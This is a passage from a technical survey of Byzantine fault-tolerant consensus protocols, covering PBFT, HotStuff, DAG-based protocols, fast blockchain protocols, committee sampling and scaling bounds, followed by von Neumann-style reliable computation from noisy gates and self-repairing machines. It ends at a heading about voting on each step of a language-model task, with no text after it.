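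The new primary collects 2*f* + 1 of these lists, including its own. For each number, it must again propose the request prepared in the latest view. It fills any gap with a request that does nothing. It sends the lists along with its proposals, so the backups can repeat the calculation and reject a primary that leaves out a decision.

One faulty backup can't force a view change, because that takes requests from at least *f* + 1 replicas. If a new view also fails, the replicas double their time-out before trying the next one. Once the network stabilizes, the time-out eventually becomes long enough for an honest primary to finish.

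Castro and Liskov tested PBFT on a file server. The replicas had to be deterministic, but a file server records when each file last changed, and the replicas' clocks differed slightly. So the primary proposed a time with each request, and every replica used either that time or one unit more than the latest time already recorded, whichever was later.

The replicated server was 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one. Much of the speedup over earlier systems came from replacing most signatures with message authentication codes, which took about 10 microseconds each, compared with 43 milliseconds to produce a signature on the same kind of processor. The tested software didn't yet implement view changes or resend lost messages, so the 3% is the slowdown when nothing goes wrong.

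### HotStuff

In PBFT, every replica sends its votes to all the others, so a single request takes 19,800 messages among 100 replicas. Replacing the primary requires even more communication. The new primary must send 67 lists to each of the 99 backups, and each list contains 67 signed messages for every pending request. With only one request pending, that is about 444,000 signatures.

In *HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018), replicas send their votes only to the leader. The leader combines 2*f* + 1 votes into one threshold signature, called a *quorum certificate*, and sends it to everyone. Three rounds of voting take 693 messages with 100 replicas. A new leader asks the other replicas for the latest certificate each holds and attaches the most recent one to its proposal, so replacing a leader requires a number of signatures proportional to *n*.

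HotStuff needs a third round of voting because two can leave the system stuck. Suppose a replica locks itself to a proposal as soon as it sees a certificate for it, and the certificate reaches only replica R before the view ends. The next leader hears only from the other replicas, so it doesn't learn about the certificate and makes a conflicting proposal, which R refuses to vote for. A faulty replica withholds its vote until the others have moved on. Its late vote produces a new certificate, which again reaches only one replica, and the same thing can happen in every view.

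PBFT avoids this problem with its bulky proofs. In Tendermint, a blockchain protocol, each new leader waits for the maximum network delay so that it hears from every honest replica. In HotStuff, a replica locks only after a quorum has confirmed receiving the certificate. At least *f* + 1 honest replicas then hold the certificate, so any new leader will hear from at least one of them.

This takes seven message delays from proposal to execution, compared with three in PBFT. Yin and colleagues recover the lost throughput by *pipelining*, in which each round of votes serves as the first round for a new proposal, the second for the proposal before it, and the third for the one before that. Pipelining doesn't shorten the time each request takes, but it lets the leader make a new proposal every round.

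In tests on Amazon's cloud, HotStuff handled more requests per second than BFT-SMaRt, a mature system similar to PBFT, with comparable latency. The machines were less than a millisecond apart, though some tests added delays of 5 or 10 milliseconds. The HotStuff prototype sent lists of ordinary signatures, so the tests don't measure what threshold signatures would save. BFT-SMaRt got stuck when the researchers forced frequent leader changes.

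### Spreading data through a graph of blocks

Combining votes doesn't reduce the work of sending out requests. *Minimmit* (Chou, Lewis-Pye and O'Grady, 2025) calculates that a leader with a one-gigabit connection needs about 400 milliseconds to send a one-megabyte block of transactions to 50 replicas. Meanwhile, the other replicas' outgoing connections are almost idle. If all 50 sent out their own blocks at once, they could in principle distribute 50 megabytes in the same time. The replicas would then only need to agree on the order of short fingerprints of blocks they already have. *Clownfish* (2026) identifies this use of every replica's bandwidth as the key to higher throughput.

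In each round of Narwhal, every replica sends a block to the others, collects signatures from 2*f* + 1 replicas confirming that they have stored it, and sends out the resulting certificate. The certificate guarantees that the block is available and that its author can't get a conflicting one certified for the same round. Each new block refers to at least 2*f* + 1 certified blocks from the round before, so the blocks form a graph.

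Bullshark gets the order from this graph. Certain blocks belong to leaders, and a later block that refers to a leader's block counts as a vote for it. When a leader's block becomes final, so do all the earlier blocks it refers to, directly or through other blocks. Every replica works out the same order from its own copy of the graph, without sending separate votes.

Certifying a block in Narwhal takes three message delays, and ordering it takes at least three more, according to *Mysticeti* (2023). The Mysticeti protocol sends blocks without certifying them first and reaches a decision in three rounds. A leader proposes a block, the next round's blocks vote for it by referring to it, and a block in the third round acts as a certificate if it refers to 2*f* + 1 of those votes. Once a replica has 2*f* + 1 such certificates, the leader's block is final. These rounds correspond to PBFT's pre-prepare,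 prepare and commit. A replica may have to fetch a missing block from others, because nobody has certified that it is available.

According to *Sharpedo* (2026), the Sui blockchain uses Mysticeti, which can treat up to *n* blocks in each round as leaders' blocks and can overlap successive decisions. In *Finding Nemo-Nemo* (2026), a study of wide-area replication, ten replicas running Mysticeti handled at least 600,000 commands per second, compared with 450,000 for Bullshark. Mysticeti's average latency was about a second lower than Bullshark's and 180 milliseconds higher than that of Nemo-Nemo, a similar protocol that tolerates only crashes. The commands were only 32 bytes long, so 600,000 per second is about 19 megabytes per second.

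Some services don't need a common order. *Multimmit* (2026) cites FastPay, in which a quorum approves each payment in a single round trip. Only an account's owner can spend from it, so the replicas just have to avoid approving two conflicting payments by the same owner.

### Deciding in two message delays

PBFT takes three message delays from proposal to decision, which is the minimum when *n* is 3*f* + 1. With more replicas, the leader's proposal and one round of votes can be enough.

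Suppose there are six replicas, one of them faulty, and a block becomes final with five votes. A new leader collects reports from five replicas, at least four of which voted for that block. One of the four may send a false report, but the other three still make up a majority of the five. With four replicas and three votes, the new leader might get only one report of the final block and two of something else.

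This simple rule requires 5*f* + 1 replicas, but Chou and colleagues give the exact requirement as *n* ≥ 5*f* − 1. Honest replicas vote for different blocks only if the old leader signed conflicting proposals. Those signatures prove that the old leader was faulty, so the new leader can ignore its report and wait for another replica's. Four replicas can therefore tolerate one fault and still decide in two delays. Larger systems need extra replicas, such as 164 instead of 100 to tolerate 33 faults.

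A protocol can also decide quickly when at most *p* replicas are faulty and use a second round of votes otherwise. *Multimmit* credits Kuznetsov, Tonkikh and Zhang with proving that this requires at least 3*f* + 2*p* − 1 replicas. With *p* = 1, the minimum is 3*f* + 1, the same as PBFT's, so a system of that size can have a fast path that works with one faulty replica. But it is hard to combine a fast path and a slower one safely. Yin and colleagues note that researchers later found a safety violation in Zyzzyva, which has a fast path.

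### The fast designs of 2025 and 2026

Several blockchain developers have recently chosen to tolerate faults in a fifth of the replicas instead of a third. Chou and colleagues argue that blockchains can now have thousands of replicas, and that corrupting a large share of them would be very expensive. This argument assumes that an attacker must break into each replica separately, so it fails if a single software bug affects most of them.

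Alpenglow, the new protocol of the Solana blockchain, is the largest deployment described here. Solana Foundation's *Alpenglow* (2026) reports that the protocol's voting part went live on 21 October 2026 in a network of 654 validators, Solana's name for its replicas. Rotor, the part that will spread blocks through the network, has no release date yet. Each validator's vote counts in proportion to the currency it has staked. A block is final after one round if validators with 80% of the stake vote for it, or after two rounds if validators with 60% vote for it in each.

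The Foundation expects blocks to become final in about 150 milliseconds, down from 12.8 seconds. Most applications had relied on an earlier confirmation instead of waiting for finality. This confirmation usually took 200 to 400 milliseconds and, according to the Foundation, had never been reversed.

The Foundation argues that two blocks can't both get 60% because that would take 120% of the stake. This holds only if less than 20% of the stake is dishonest, since a dishonest validator can vote twice. The Foundation also says that the protocol tolerates another 20% being offline. Chou and colleagues object that this tolerance depends on dishonest leaders being unable to send conflicting proposals in a certain way, which partial synchrony doesn't guarantee. Validators also had to run software based on Agave for the switch, so a bug in that code base could affect far more than 20% of the stake.

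Minimmit has no slow path and uses two vote thresholds. With 50 replicas and up to nine faults, a block becomes final with 41 votes, but replicas move on to the next leader after 19. Any group of 41 and any group of 19 share at least ten replicas, at least one of which must be honest. So once a block has 19 votes, no rival block in that view can become final, and the next leader can safely build on it.

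There is less evidence that anyone relies on Minimmit. Steve (2026), in *Will GTE adopt Commonware?*, reported that the blockchain project GTE had unveiled its own implementation of the protocol, but this does not show that a network is running it. *Fast Tendermint* (2026) adapts Tendermint to decide in two delays but leaves the full implementation for future work. Tempo, a blockchain for payments, kept the one-third limit on its test network, where four validators ran a three-delay protocol called Simplex.

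A protocol with fewer message delays can still take longer to decide if it needs a larger quorum, because it has to wait for slower replicas. *Orcaella* (2026) found that its two-delay protocol lost its advantage when the quorum had to include a remote region that the three-delay protocol could leave out. The Solana Foundation notes that validators with 60% of the stake, if they are close together, can finish two rounds before a widely spread group with 80% finishes one.

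The table gives recent measurements. Chou and colleagues simulated their three protocols with typical delays between Amazon data centres and no attackers. They measured latency from just after a transaction misses one block until the next block is final. The Alpenglow figures come from a test network, as reported in *What Solana's Alpenglow Upgrade Changes* by the trade publication Solana Compass.

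| Protocol | Faults tolerated | Set-up | Throughput | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullshark | Under 1/3 | 10 replicas | 450,000 commands/s | About 1,020 ms above Mysticeti |
| Mysticeti | Under 1/3 | 10 replicas | At least 600,000 commands/s | 180 ms above a crash-only protocol |
| Simplex | Under 1/3 | Simulation, 50 replicas in ten regions | 32 KB every 195 ms | 494 ms |
| Kudzu | Under 1/5 | Same | 32 KB every 190 ms | 410 ms |
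| Minimmit | Under 1/5 | Same | 32 KB every 146 ms, about 1,000 transactions/s | 366 ms |
| Minimmit, larger blocks | Under 1/5 | Same | About 10,000 transactions/s | 1,164 ms |
| Alpenglow | Under 1/5 | Test network, 96 validators, August 2026 | A block every 214 ms | About 100 ms for 96% of blocks |

### Leaders that are slow on purpose

None of these measurements includes a leader that tries to slow the system down. In PBFT, a backup restarts its timer each time it executes a request it was waiting for. If the time-out is two seconds, a faulty primary can process one batch of requests every 1.9 seconds without being replaced. If an honest primary would process a batch every 10 milliseconds, the faulty one makes the service 190 times slower. The faulty primary signs nothing false, and its messages look the same as those of an honest primary on a slow connection.

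Expelling slow replicas is unsafe. Castro and Liskov criticise two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, for doing this. An attacker could delay messages from honest replicas until the others expelled them, and faulty replicas could eventually make up too much of the group. Shorter time-outs have a similar problem, because an honest primary on a slow connection would lose its position.

Many newer protocols instead change the leader in every view, which limits how long each faulty leader can do harm, but the delays still add up. Suppose Minimmit's 50 replicas wait up to one second for a proposal, and nine faulty leaders each use almost all of that time. A full rotation would then take about 15 seconds instead of 7.3, so the system would produce blocks at about half its normal rate. In a graph protocol, a slow leader delays only the ordering. The other replicas keep distributing their blocks,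 and the next leader's block can finalize all of those blocks at once.

A leader can misuse other kinds of leeway in the same way. In Alpenglow, each leader sets the timestamp on its own block. When blocks are 200 milliseconds apart, that timestamp can be up to 400 milliseconds after the previous block's. A dishonest leader can therefore push the network's clock 200 milliseconds ahead without breaking any rule, and honest leaders then have to hold the clock back until real time catches up.

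## Can agreement scale to thousands of components?

When every component sends its vote to every other, one round takes *n*(*n* − 1) messages, or 9,900 for 100 components and about 100 million for 10,000. Each of the 10,000 components also has to check 9,999 votes, which takes about half a second of computing per round if one check takes 50 microseconds. King and Saia (2010), in *Breaking the O(n^2) Bit Barrier*, quote engineers who had ruled out Byzantine agreement among large numbers of replicas for this reason.

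Collecting votes through a leader, as HotStuff does, reduces traffic as long as the leaders follow the protocol. But a deterministic protocol still needs on the order of *f*² messages in the worst case, and every component still votes on every decision. Larger systems are therefore designed to involve only some of the components in each decision.

### Groups of groups

One way to scale agreement is to arrange the components in a hierarchy. Four components form a group, which reaches agreement internally and then acts as a single component. Four such groups form a larger group, and so on. Each group tolerates one faulty member at its own level. Five levels hold 4⁵ = 1,024 components.

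An attacker who can choose his targets needs few corruptions to break this system. Two faulty members are enough to make a group of four unreliable. With 16 components, he can break two of the four groups, and so the whole system, by corrupting two components in each, or 4 in total. If all 16 voted together, they would tolerate five faults, so he would need 6. Each extra level quadruples the number of components but only doubles the number he must corrupt, so √*n* well-placed corruptions are enough to break a system of *n* components. At five levels he needs 2⁵ = 32, compared with 342 if all 1,024 components voted together.

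Random faults do much less harm. If each member fails independently with probability *p*, a group of four has two or more faulty members with probability 6*p*² − 8*p*³ + 3*p*⁴. Starting from 10%, this gives 5.2% for the smallest groups, then 1.5%, 0.14%, 0.001% and finally about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the whole system. About 102 random faults therefore almost never break the system, although 32 faults in chosen positions always can. If more than about 23% of the components fail, the probability of failure rises with each level.

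A hierarchy saves messages only if each group can send a single result, for example one that three of its four members have signed. If every member of one group instead writes to every member of the others, the five levels together take 1,047,552 messages, as many as one round among all 1,024 components.

### Random committees

Another option is to choose a committee at random. Abraham and colleagues describe a simple version in which a shared random string determines the members. The members run an agreement protocol among themselves and send the result to everyone else, and each recipient accepts the majority result. With 10,000 components and a committee of 500, one round among the members takes about 250,000 messages, and announcing the result takes about 5 million.

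The committee may, by chance, contain too many corrupt members. Suppose 20% of all components are corrupt, and the committee's protocol fails if at least a third of its members are. We can bound the chance of failure by giving each possible committee a score of 2^*k*, where *k* is its number of corrupt members. Each randomly chosen member multiplies the score by 2 with probability 0.2 and by 1 otherwise, which is 1.2 on average, so the average score of a committee with *c* members is 1.2^*c*. A committee that is at least a third corrupt scores at least 2^(*c*/3), or about 1.26^*c*. If such committees made up more than (1.2/1.26)^*c* of the total, they alone would raise the average above 1.2^*c*. The chance of drawing one is therefore at most about 0.952^*c*, which is 0.8% for 100 members and 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for 500.

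This is an example of a *Chernoff bound*. For any corrupt share *p* below a third, the best choice of multiplier gives a bound of e^(−*Dc*), where

*D* = ⅓ ln(1/(3*p*)) + ⅔ ln(2/(3(1 − *p*))).

The table gives the resulting upper limit on the chance that at least a third of a committee is corrupt.

| Committee members | 20% corrupt overall | 25% corrupt overall | 30% corrupt overall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
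| 100 | 0.8% | 18% | 77% |
| 500 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.02% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 7 × 10⁻²² | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 7% |
| 10,000 | Below 10⁻²⁰⁰ | Below 10⁻⁷⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

As the corrupt share approaches one third, *D* shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap takes about four times as many members. *Blockene* (2020), a design for running a blockchain on mobile phones, shows the same pattern. Its average committee has 820 members if 20% of the phones are corrupt, 2,000 at 25% and 14,000 at 30%, assuming 80% of its supporting servers are also corrupt. A system with a few thousand components can therefore rely on sampling at 20% but gains little from it at 30%. Above one third, enlarging the committee makes it more likely to be bad. A single defect in shared software could push the corrupt share that high.

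The Chernoff bound is somewhat pessimistic. *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018) calculates the probability exactly and finds that when 25% of the network is corrupt, a committee needs just over 600 members for a one-in-a-million risk, while the bound gives about 800. If the committee's protocol needs only an honest majority, 80 members are enough. *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* (2021) considers a network of 4,000 members, of which 1,333, just under a third, are malicious. A random committee of 240 loses its honest majority with a probability below 2.8 × 10⁻⁸.

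A system that draws a new committee for every decision risks drawing a bad one each time. If 20% of all components are corrupt and the system draws one 500-member committee per second, the chance of at least one bad committee in a year is at most about 0.08%. With 100-member committees, the upper bound is about one bad committee every two minutes.

### A lottery that hides the winners

These figures assume that the attacker corrupts components before the draw. If he can wait until he knows which components are on a 500-member committee, he needs to corrupt only 167 of them, less than 2% of a system with 10,000 components. *Algorand* (Chen and Micali, 2016) presents a blockchain protocol that keeps the committee members secret until they send their messages.

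Each participant applies a *verifiable random function* to a public random value, the *seed*, using its own secret key. This produces a number that nobody else can predict and a proof that the number is correct. If the number is below a set threshold, the participant is on the committee. Each committee member attaches the proof to its vote, and anyone can check the proof with the member's public key. The participants choose the committee without exchanging messages.

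When the attacker sees a member's vote, he learns who the member is, but the vote is already on its way. A new committee handles the next step. Members keep no private information apart from their keys, so any participant can take over from any other.

The attacker must not be able to influence the seed either. If the payments in the last block directly determined the next leader, he could try different payments until one of his own participants was chosen. Chen and Micali warn that he could make every leader malicious this way while controlling only a thousandth of the participants. Algorand therefore uses a separate seed that he can neither predict nor influence.

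The attacker might also corrupt a member that has just voted for 1 and make it vote for 0 in the same round. To prevent this, Algorand's members sign each vote with a temporary key and immediately erase the key. Abraham and colleagues avoid erasing keys by holding separate lotteries for the right to vote for 0 and for 1. A component that has won one lottery is no more likely than any other to win the other lottery, so the attacker gains nothing by picking it. Their protocol still needs public keys set up in advance. They prove that without any setup, a protocol in which only *C* components broadcast can't reliably tolerate *C* adaptive corruptions.

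In a later paper also called *Algorand*, Gilad, Hemo and colleagues tested a prototype on 1,000 virtual machines, each simulating up to 500 users. It confirmed a one-megabyte block in about 22 seconds with 50,000 users, and the time hardly changed with 500,000. Algorand weights each user's chance of selection by the money in their account, so nobody gains by registering thousands of false identities. More than two-thirds of the money must therefore belong to honest users. The system also makes progress only while most honest users can reach most others within a known time.

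### Networks with few connections

Both all-to-all voting and committees assume that any component can reach any other. If faulty components may relay messages, this requires at least 2*f* + 1 neighbours per component by Dolev's connectivity condition, or 667 when *f* is 333. *Fault Tolerance in Networks of Bounded Degree* (Dwork, Peleg and colleagues, 1988) considered this impractical for large systems, in which the number of faults grows but the number of connections per machine hardly does. It proposed *almost-everywhere agreement*, which requires nearly all honest components to decide the same value but guarantees nothing for the few others. Some loss is unavoidable, since a component with four neighbours can't reliably learn what the others decided if all four are faulty.

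The method simulates a fully connected network. Each component has a fixed set of *s* relays. To send a message, a component gives one copy to each of its relays. The copies travel along *s* separate routes to the recipient's relays, which forward them to the recipient. The recipient takes the majority value.

The method abandons any component if faults block at least an eighth of the paths to or from its relays. When two of the remaining components communicate, faults spoil less than an eighth of the copies at each end and at most *f* copies in the middle. If *f* is below *s*/4, more than half the copies arrive intact. The remaining components can then run an ordinary agreement protocol, which treats the abandoned ones as additional faults.

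On a *butterfly*, a regular network with four connections per component, at most on the order of *f* log *f* components are abandoned, for *f* up to the order of *n*/log *n*. But the constants are large. With 10,240 components, every message needs 1,024 copies, and the proven upper bound for ten faults is 2,300 abandoned components.

Bafna and Minzer (2025), in *Constant Degree Networks for Almost-Everywhere Reliable Transmission*, solved the main problem that this work left open. They construct networks that tolerate a fixed fraction of corrupt components while the number of connections per component stays fixed as the system grows. The computation needed to send a message grows only as a power of log *n*. They start with a network that has more connections and replace each component with a small network whose members jointly do its work. Repeating this step reduces the number of connections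 each component needs.

These guarantees hold wherever the faults occur, so an attacker can't break the system by choosing targets well. The attacker can still choose which honest components to isolate. If each component has four connections, corrupting a component's four neighbors is enough to isolate it, so a designer shouldn't give any single component an essential job.

### Agreement with fewer than *n*² bits

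If all components can communicate directly, those that haven't learned the result can ask the others for it. King and Saia use this to bring every honest component to agreement. Ignoring logarithmic factors, each component sends on the order of √*n* bits, for a total of about *n*^1.5. Their protocol tolerates an adaptive attacker who controls just under a third of the components, but it needs a known limit on message delay and a private channel between every pair. It also has a small chance of failure, which lets it use less communication than the minimum for deterministic protocols.

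In an earlier protocol, components elected representatives, who competed in further rounds until only a small committee remained. An adaptive attacker could wait and corrupt the winners. In King and Saia's version, lists of random numbers compete instead of components. Each component generates a list, divides it into secret shares and gives them to a small group. When a list wins, the group divides the shares again among a larger group and erases its own copies. The further a list advances, the more components the attacker has to corrupt to read or destroy it. The winning lists provide the shared coin tosses for a protocol that brings almost all honest components to agreement.

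Every component then asks randomly chosen others for the result, in case it was left behind. Faulty components could send so many requests that answering them all would again take on the order of *n*² messages. To prevent this, each request carries a label between 1 and √*n*. After the requests have gone out, the components that already agree choose one label at random and answer only requests with that label. With 10,000 components there are 100 labels, and the attacker can't tell in advance which one to flood. Because the lines are private, he also can't see which honest components a given component has asked.

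This protocol would save nothing in a system with a few thousand components. The smallest groups in its tournament have log³ *n* members. With base-2 logarithms, that is about 990 members in a system of 1,000 components and 7,900 in a system of a million. King and Saia ask whether their techniques could lead to a practical algorithm.

Agreement takes fewer messages against a static adversary. Kumar and Molla use a shared coin, tossed after the adversary has chosen which components to corrupt, to pick a committee of order log *n* components. The members don't know which of their lines lead to other members, so each contacts on the order of √(*n* log *n*) random referees. Any two members then very probably share an honest referee, which passes signed messages between them. If only some honest components need the result, this takes on the order of √*n* messages, ignoring logarithmic factors.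 Informing all of them raises the total to the order of *n* log *n*.

The number of messages honest components send can also depend on how much the faulty ones send. *Scalable and Secure Computation Among Strangers* (Augustine, King and colleagues, 2019) gives a protocol in which the honest components send on the order of (*T* + *n*) log *n* messages, where *T* is the number of bits the faulty components send, or *n*² if that is smaller. An attacker who floods the system therefore has to send about as much as the honest components do, apart from the logarithmic factor. The protocol works against a static adversary that controls less than a quarter of the components.

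### Attackers who can erase a message

Algorand and the King-Saia protocol both assume that a message still arrives if the attacker corrupts its sender just after the message is sent. An attacker who controls the routers between components might be able to delete the message. Abraham and colleagues proved that the quadratic minimum applies even to randomised protocols when the attacker can do this.

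Their proof adapts Dolev and Reischuk's, in which the attacker cuts off one honest component, *p*, by corrupting every component that would send it a message. In a deterministic protocol, the attacker can calculate in advance which components those are. Random choices prevent that calculation, but an attacker who can delete messages after they are sent can wait for each message to *p* to appear, then corrupt its sender and delete it.

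Suppose an honest sender broadcasts 0. The attacker chooses a group of *f*/2 components that would each decide 0 at most half the time if they received nothing. (If there is no such group, the same argument works with 0 and 1 exchanged.) He picks one member, *p*, at random and corrupts the rest of the group. If the protocol uses few messages, *p* will probably be sent no more than *f*/2, and the attacker can delete them all. The components outside the group can't tell whether *p* is cut off or is corrupt and ignoring its messages, so they normally decide 0, while *p* fails to decide 0 at least half the time.

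A protocol that succeeds with probability ¾ + ε must therefore send at least (ε*f*)² messages on average. For a 95% success rate, this minimum is only about 4,400 messages when *f* = 333 but 4.4 billion when *f* = 333,000.

A hidden committee gives little protection here, because its members reveal themselves when they vote. If a decision needs two-thirds of a 500-member committee, the attacker can block it by deleting 167 votes. With 2,000 corruptions, he could do this to eleven committees in a row. He could also delete only the copies addressed to certain components, so that some see enough votes for a decision and others don't. Several older protocols in which every component votes can withstand this attacker, because he reaches his limit of *f* corruptions before he has silenced enough components.

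## Can noisy parts compute reliably?

The protocols so far assume that honest components work perfectly. Suppose instead that every component makes a random error with small probability ε at each step. In a system with a million components and ε = 1%, about 10,000 err at each step, and the set changes each time, so no component is reliable enough to check the others.

*Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952) shows how to compute with noisy parts. The parts are *gates*, which take in a few bits and output one. A gate is *ε-noisy* if it outputs the wrong bit with probability ε, independently of every other gate.

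Without correction, errors build up. Suppose a gate stores one bit by feeding its output back to itself. Each cycle flips the bit with probability ε, so the gap between its chance of being correct and 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 1%, the stored bit is correct 57% of the time after 100 cycles and 51% after 200.

### Voting with noisy gates

Von Neumann's remedy is to build the machine three times, give all three copies the same input and pass their outputs to a majority gate. Let η be the probability that any one copy is wrong, and suppose the copies err independently. At least two of them are wrong with probability 3η²(1 − η) + η³, or 3η² − 2η³. The majority gate may then flip the result, with probability ε. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong or the gate errs, but not both, so

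new error = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

A designer can treat the whole arrangement as one machine and triple it again. With ε = 1% and copies that are wrong 10% of the time, one vote reduces the error to 3.7%, a second to 1.4% and a third to 1.06%. With more votes, the error settles at 1.03%. It can't fall below 1%, because the last gate errs that often whatever its inputs are.

To see when voting helps at all, write η as ½ − *d*, where *d* is the lead over a coin toss. The formula becomes

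new *d* = (1 − 2ε)(1.5*d* − 2*d*³).

The vote multiplies a small lead by almost 1.5, and the gate's own noise multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The lead can grow only if 1.5(1 − 2ε) is more than 1, so ε must be below 1/6. At 1/6 or above, each further vote brings the output closer to a coin toss. Just below 1/6, voting works but achieves little; at ε = 16%, the error settles at 38%.

This calculation applies only when all three inputs should be the same. The gates that do the computing combine different bits, and a mistake in any one of those bits can spoil the output. Von Neumann therefore put a vote before every computing gate. His proof for this arrangement requires ε to be below 0.73%, and each step in the computation triples the size of the circuit. A calculation 160 steps long would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many gates, so he called the method impractical.

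### Bundles of wires

His second method, *multiplexing*, sends each bit along a bundle of *N* wires. If at least 93% of the wires carry a 1, the bundle counts as a 1, and if at most 7% do, it counts as a 0. Anything in between is a malfunction. Each original gate becomes *N* gates, each of which takes one wire from every input bundle.

Errors can add up as bundles pass through these gates, so each computing stage needs a restoring stage after it. In the version with majority gates, the restoring stage splits every wire into three, shuffles the copies and feeds them in threes to *N* majority gates. If 10% of the wires are wrong, about 2.8% of the gates' outputs will be wrong, not counting the gates' own errors. Without the shuffle, all three copies of a wire would go to the same gate, which would reproduce any error on that wire.

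Von Neumann calculated failure rates for a version built from NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. This version works if ε, the probability that a gate errs, is below 1.07%. With ε = 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires fails in about 3% of operations, but a bundle of 10,000 fails in about three of every ten billion. The result can be more reliable than any single gate because no single gate produces it. A user who needs the answer on one wire still depends on the gate that reads the bundle.

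Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every 5 microseconds, that should run for eight hours between errors. Each wire would have to be replaced by a bundle of 14,000 wires, and each gate by 42,000 gates. He thought this impractical with the technology of the time but not necessarily for a nervous system. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

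### How much noise is too much?

Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, recounts how others found the exact limits. They are known for *formulas*, circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one place. Hajek and Weller proved that 1/6 is the limit for formulas of three-input gates. Evans and Schulman extended this to any odd number of inputs *k*, with the limit

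½ − 2^(*k*−2) / (*k* × C(*k* − 1, (*k* − 1)/2)),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Evans and Pippenger showed that two-input NAND gates are sufficient for any computation when each errs with the same probability below (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%. Unger proved that no other choice of two-input gates does better.

Exact limits are harder to establish for ordinary circuits, which can reuse a gate's output in several places. Evans and Schulman derived an upper limit on tolerable noise by bounding how much information survives, and *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) re-derives it. An ε-noisy gate passes on at most (1 − 2ε)² of the information its inputs carry about any given bit. Each layer of *k*-input gates can multiply the number of routes from the inputs to the output by *k*. If *k*(1 − 2ε)²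 is 1 or less, the extra routes can't make up for the loss, and the output of a large circuit barely depends on some of its inputs.

| Inputs per gate | Exact limit on ε for formulas | Ceiling for any circuit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% |

Unger conjectures that the 8.9% limit also holds for circuits of two-input gates.

Noise also makes computations slower. According to Sun's bound, a large circuit of three-input gates with 10% noise needs at least 68% more layers than the minimum for perfect gates.

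*Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) reviews the later constructions, in which several noisy copies of the computation run in parallel and majority gates repeatedly correct them. The majority gates' error rate must be below the limit, but the gates that do the computing can err with any probability below one half, because voting can correct their output as long as it is right more often than wrong.

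### How many extra gates?

A circuit with *m* gates can fail at any of them, so each multiplexed operation must have a failure probability well below 1/*m*. This probability falls exponentially with bundle size, so the bundles only have to grow with log *m*. At ε = 0.5%, doubling the circuit adds about 360 wires to each bundle. Von Neumann had only argued that a complicated enough shuffle would work. Dobrushin and Ortyukov, and later Pippenger, proved that a logarithmic factor is always enough.

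This factor is unavoidable for some functions, such as *parity*, which is 1 if an odd number of the input bits are 1. If an input bit goes to only *r* gates, there is a chance of about ε^*r* that errors make all of them respond as if the bit were flipped, which changes the answer. With ε = 1%, a million input bits and three gates per bit, this happens to about one bit on average. So *r* has to grow with the logarithm of the number of input bits.

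*On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks with Noisy Gates* (Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis) proved that parity requires the logarithmic factor. *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates* (Gács and Gál, 1994) extended the result to any function for which some input has *s* bits that would each change the answer if flipped. Such a function needs on the order of *s* log *s* gates. Dobrushin and Ortyukov had stated this theorem in 1977, but Pippenger and colleagues found errors in the 1977 proof.

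In 1985, Pippenger showed that almost all functions need only a constant factor more gates when gates are noisy. Almost every function of *n* bits takes on the order of 2^*n*/*n* gates even without noise, so a minimum of *n* log *n* is negligible. But the functions people compute in practice usually have much smaller circuits.

### Machines that repair themselves

A circuit handles one input and stops, while a computer has to keep its memory intact for as long as it runs. Gács (1986) points out that stored information decays unless something maintains it, so a reliable machine made of noisy parts must do a great deal in parallel. If a single processor checked a large memory one cell at a time, the rest of the memory would decay while it worked.

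One model for this is the *cellular automaton*, a grid of identical cells that all update at once based on their neighbours. In Toom's rule for a two-dimensional grid, each cell adopts the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. This rule preserves one bit despite a small rate of random errors. A wrong cell at the north-eastern corner of a patch of errors has correct northern and eastern neighbours, so they outvote it and the patch shrinks from that corner.

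Gács showed that even a single row of noisy cells can carry out arbitrarily long computations. This is difficult because errors can damage the correction mechanism as well as the data. Von Neumann could assume that his wiring was permanent, but a row of identical cells is organised only by what the cells store. In Gács's construction, a group of cells jointly simulates one cell of a larger automaton, groups of those simulate a still larger one, and so on. Each level repairs isolated errors in the level below, including damage to its organisation. Higher levels handle larger bursts of errors, which are rarer.

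As in the hierarchy of four-member groups, each level is more reliable than the one below it if random faults are rare enough at the lowest level. If a group fails only when two of its parts fail together, its probability of failure is about *Cp*², where *p* is the probability that a part fails and *C* reflects the number of possible pairs. The group is therefore more reliable than its parts only if *p* is below 1/*C*.

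The *quantum threshold theorem* rests on the same calculation. Quantum bits (qubits) are much noisier than ordinary bits, and an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, so a simple vote among copies is impossible. An error-correcting code instead spreads one logical qubit over many physical qubits. The machine repeatedly measures relations between the physical qubits that reveal errors without revealing the data. Several groups proved in the 1990s that such codes can support quantum computations of any length if errors are rare enough and not too strongly correlated. The extra hardware grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's size.

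Experiments have now reached this regime. In 2024, Google's quantum computing team reported tests of three sizes of code on a superconducting chip. Each step up in size roughly halved the error rate, and the largest code, which used 101 qubits, had an error rate of 0.143% per correction cycle. A Harvard-led team has since shown below-threshold correction with neutral atoms. Google's team also tested a simpler type of code at larger sizes and found that bursts of correlated errors, about one an hour, kept larger codes from reducing the error rate below a certain level.

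### Voting on each step of a language-model task

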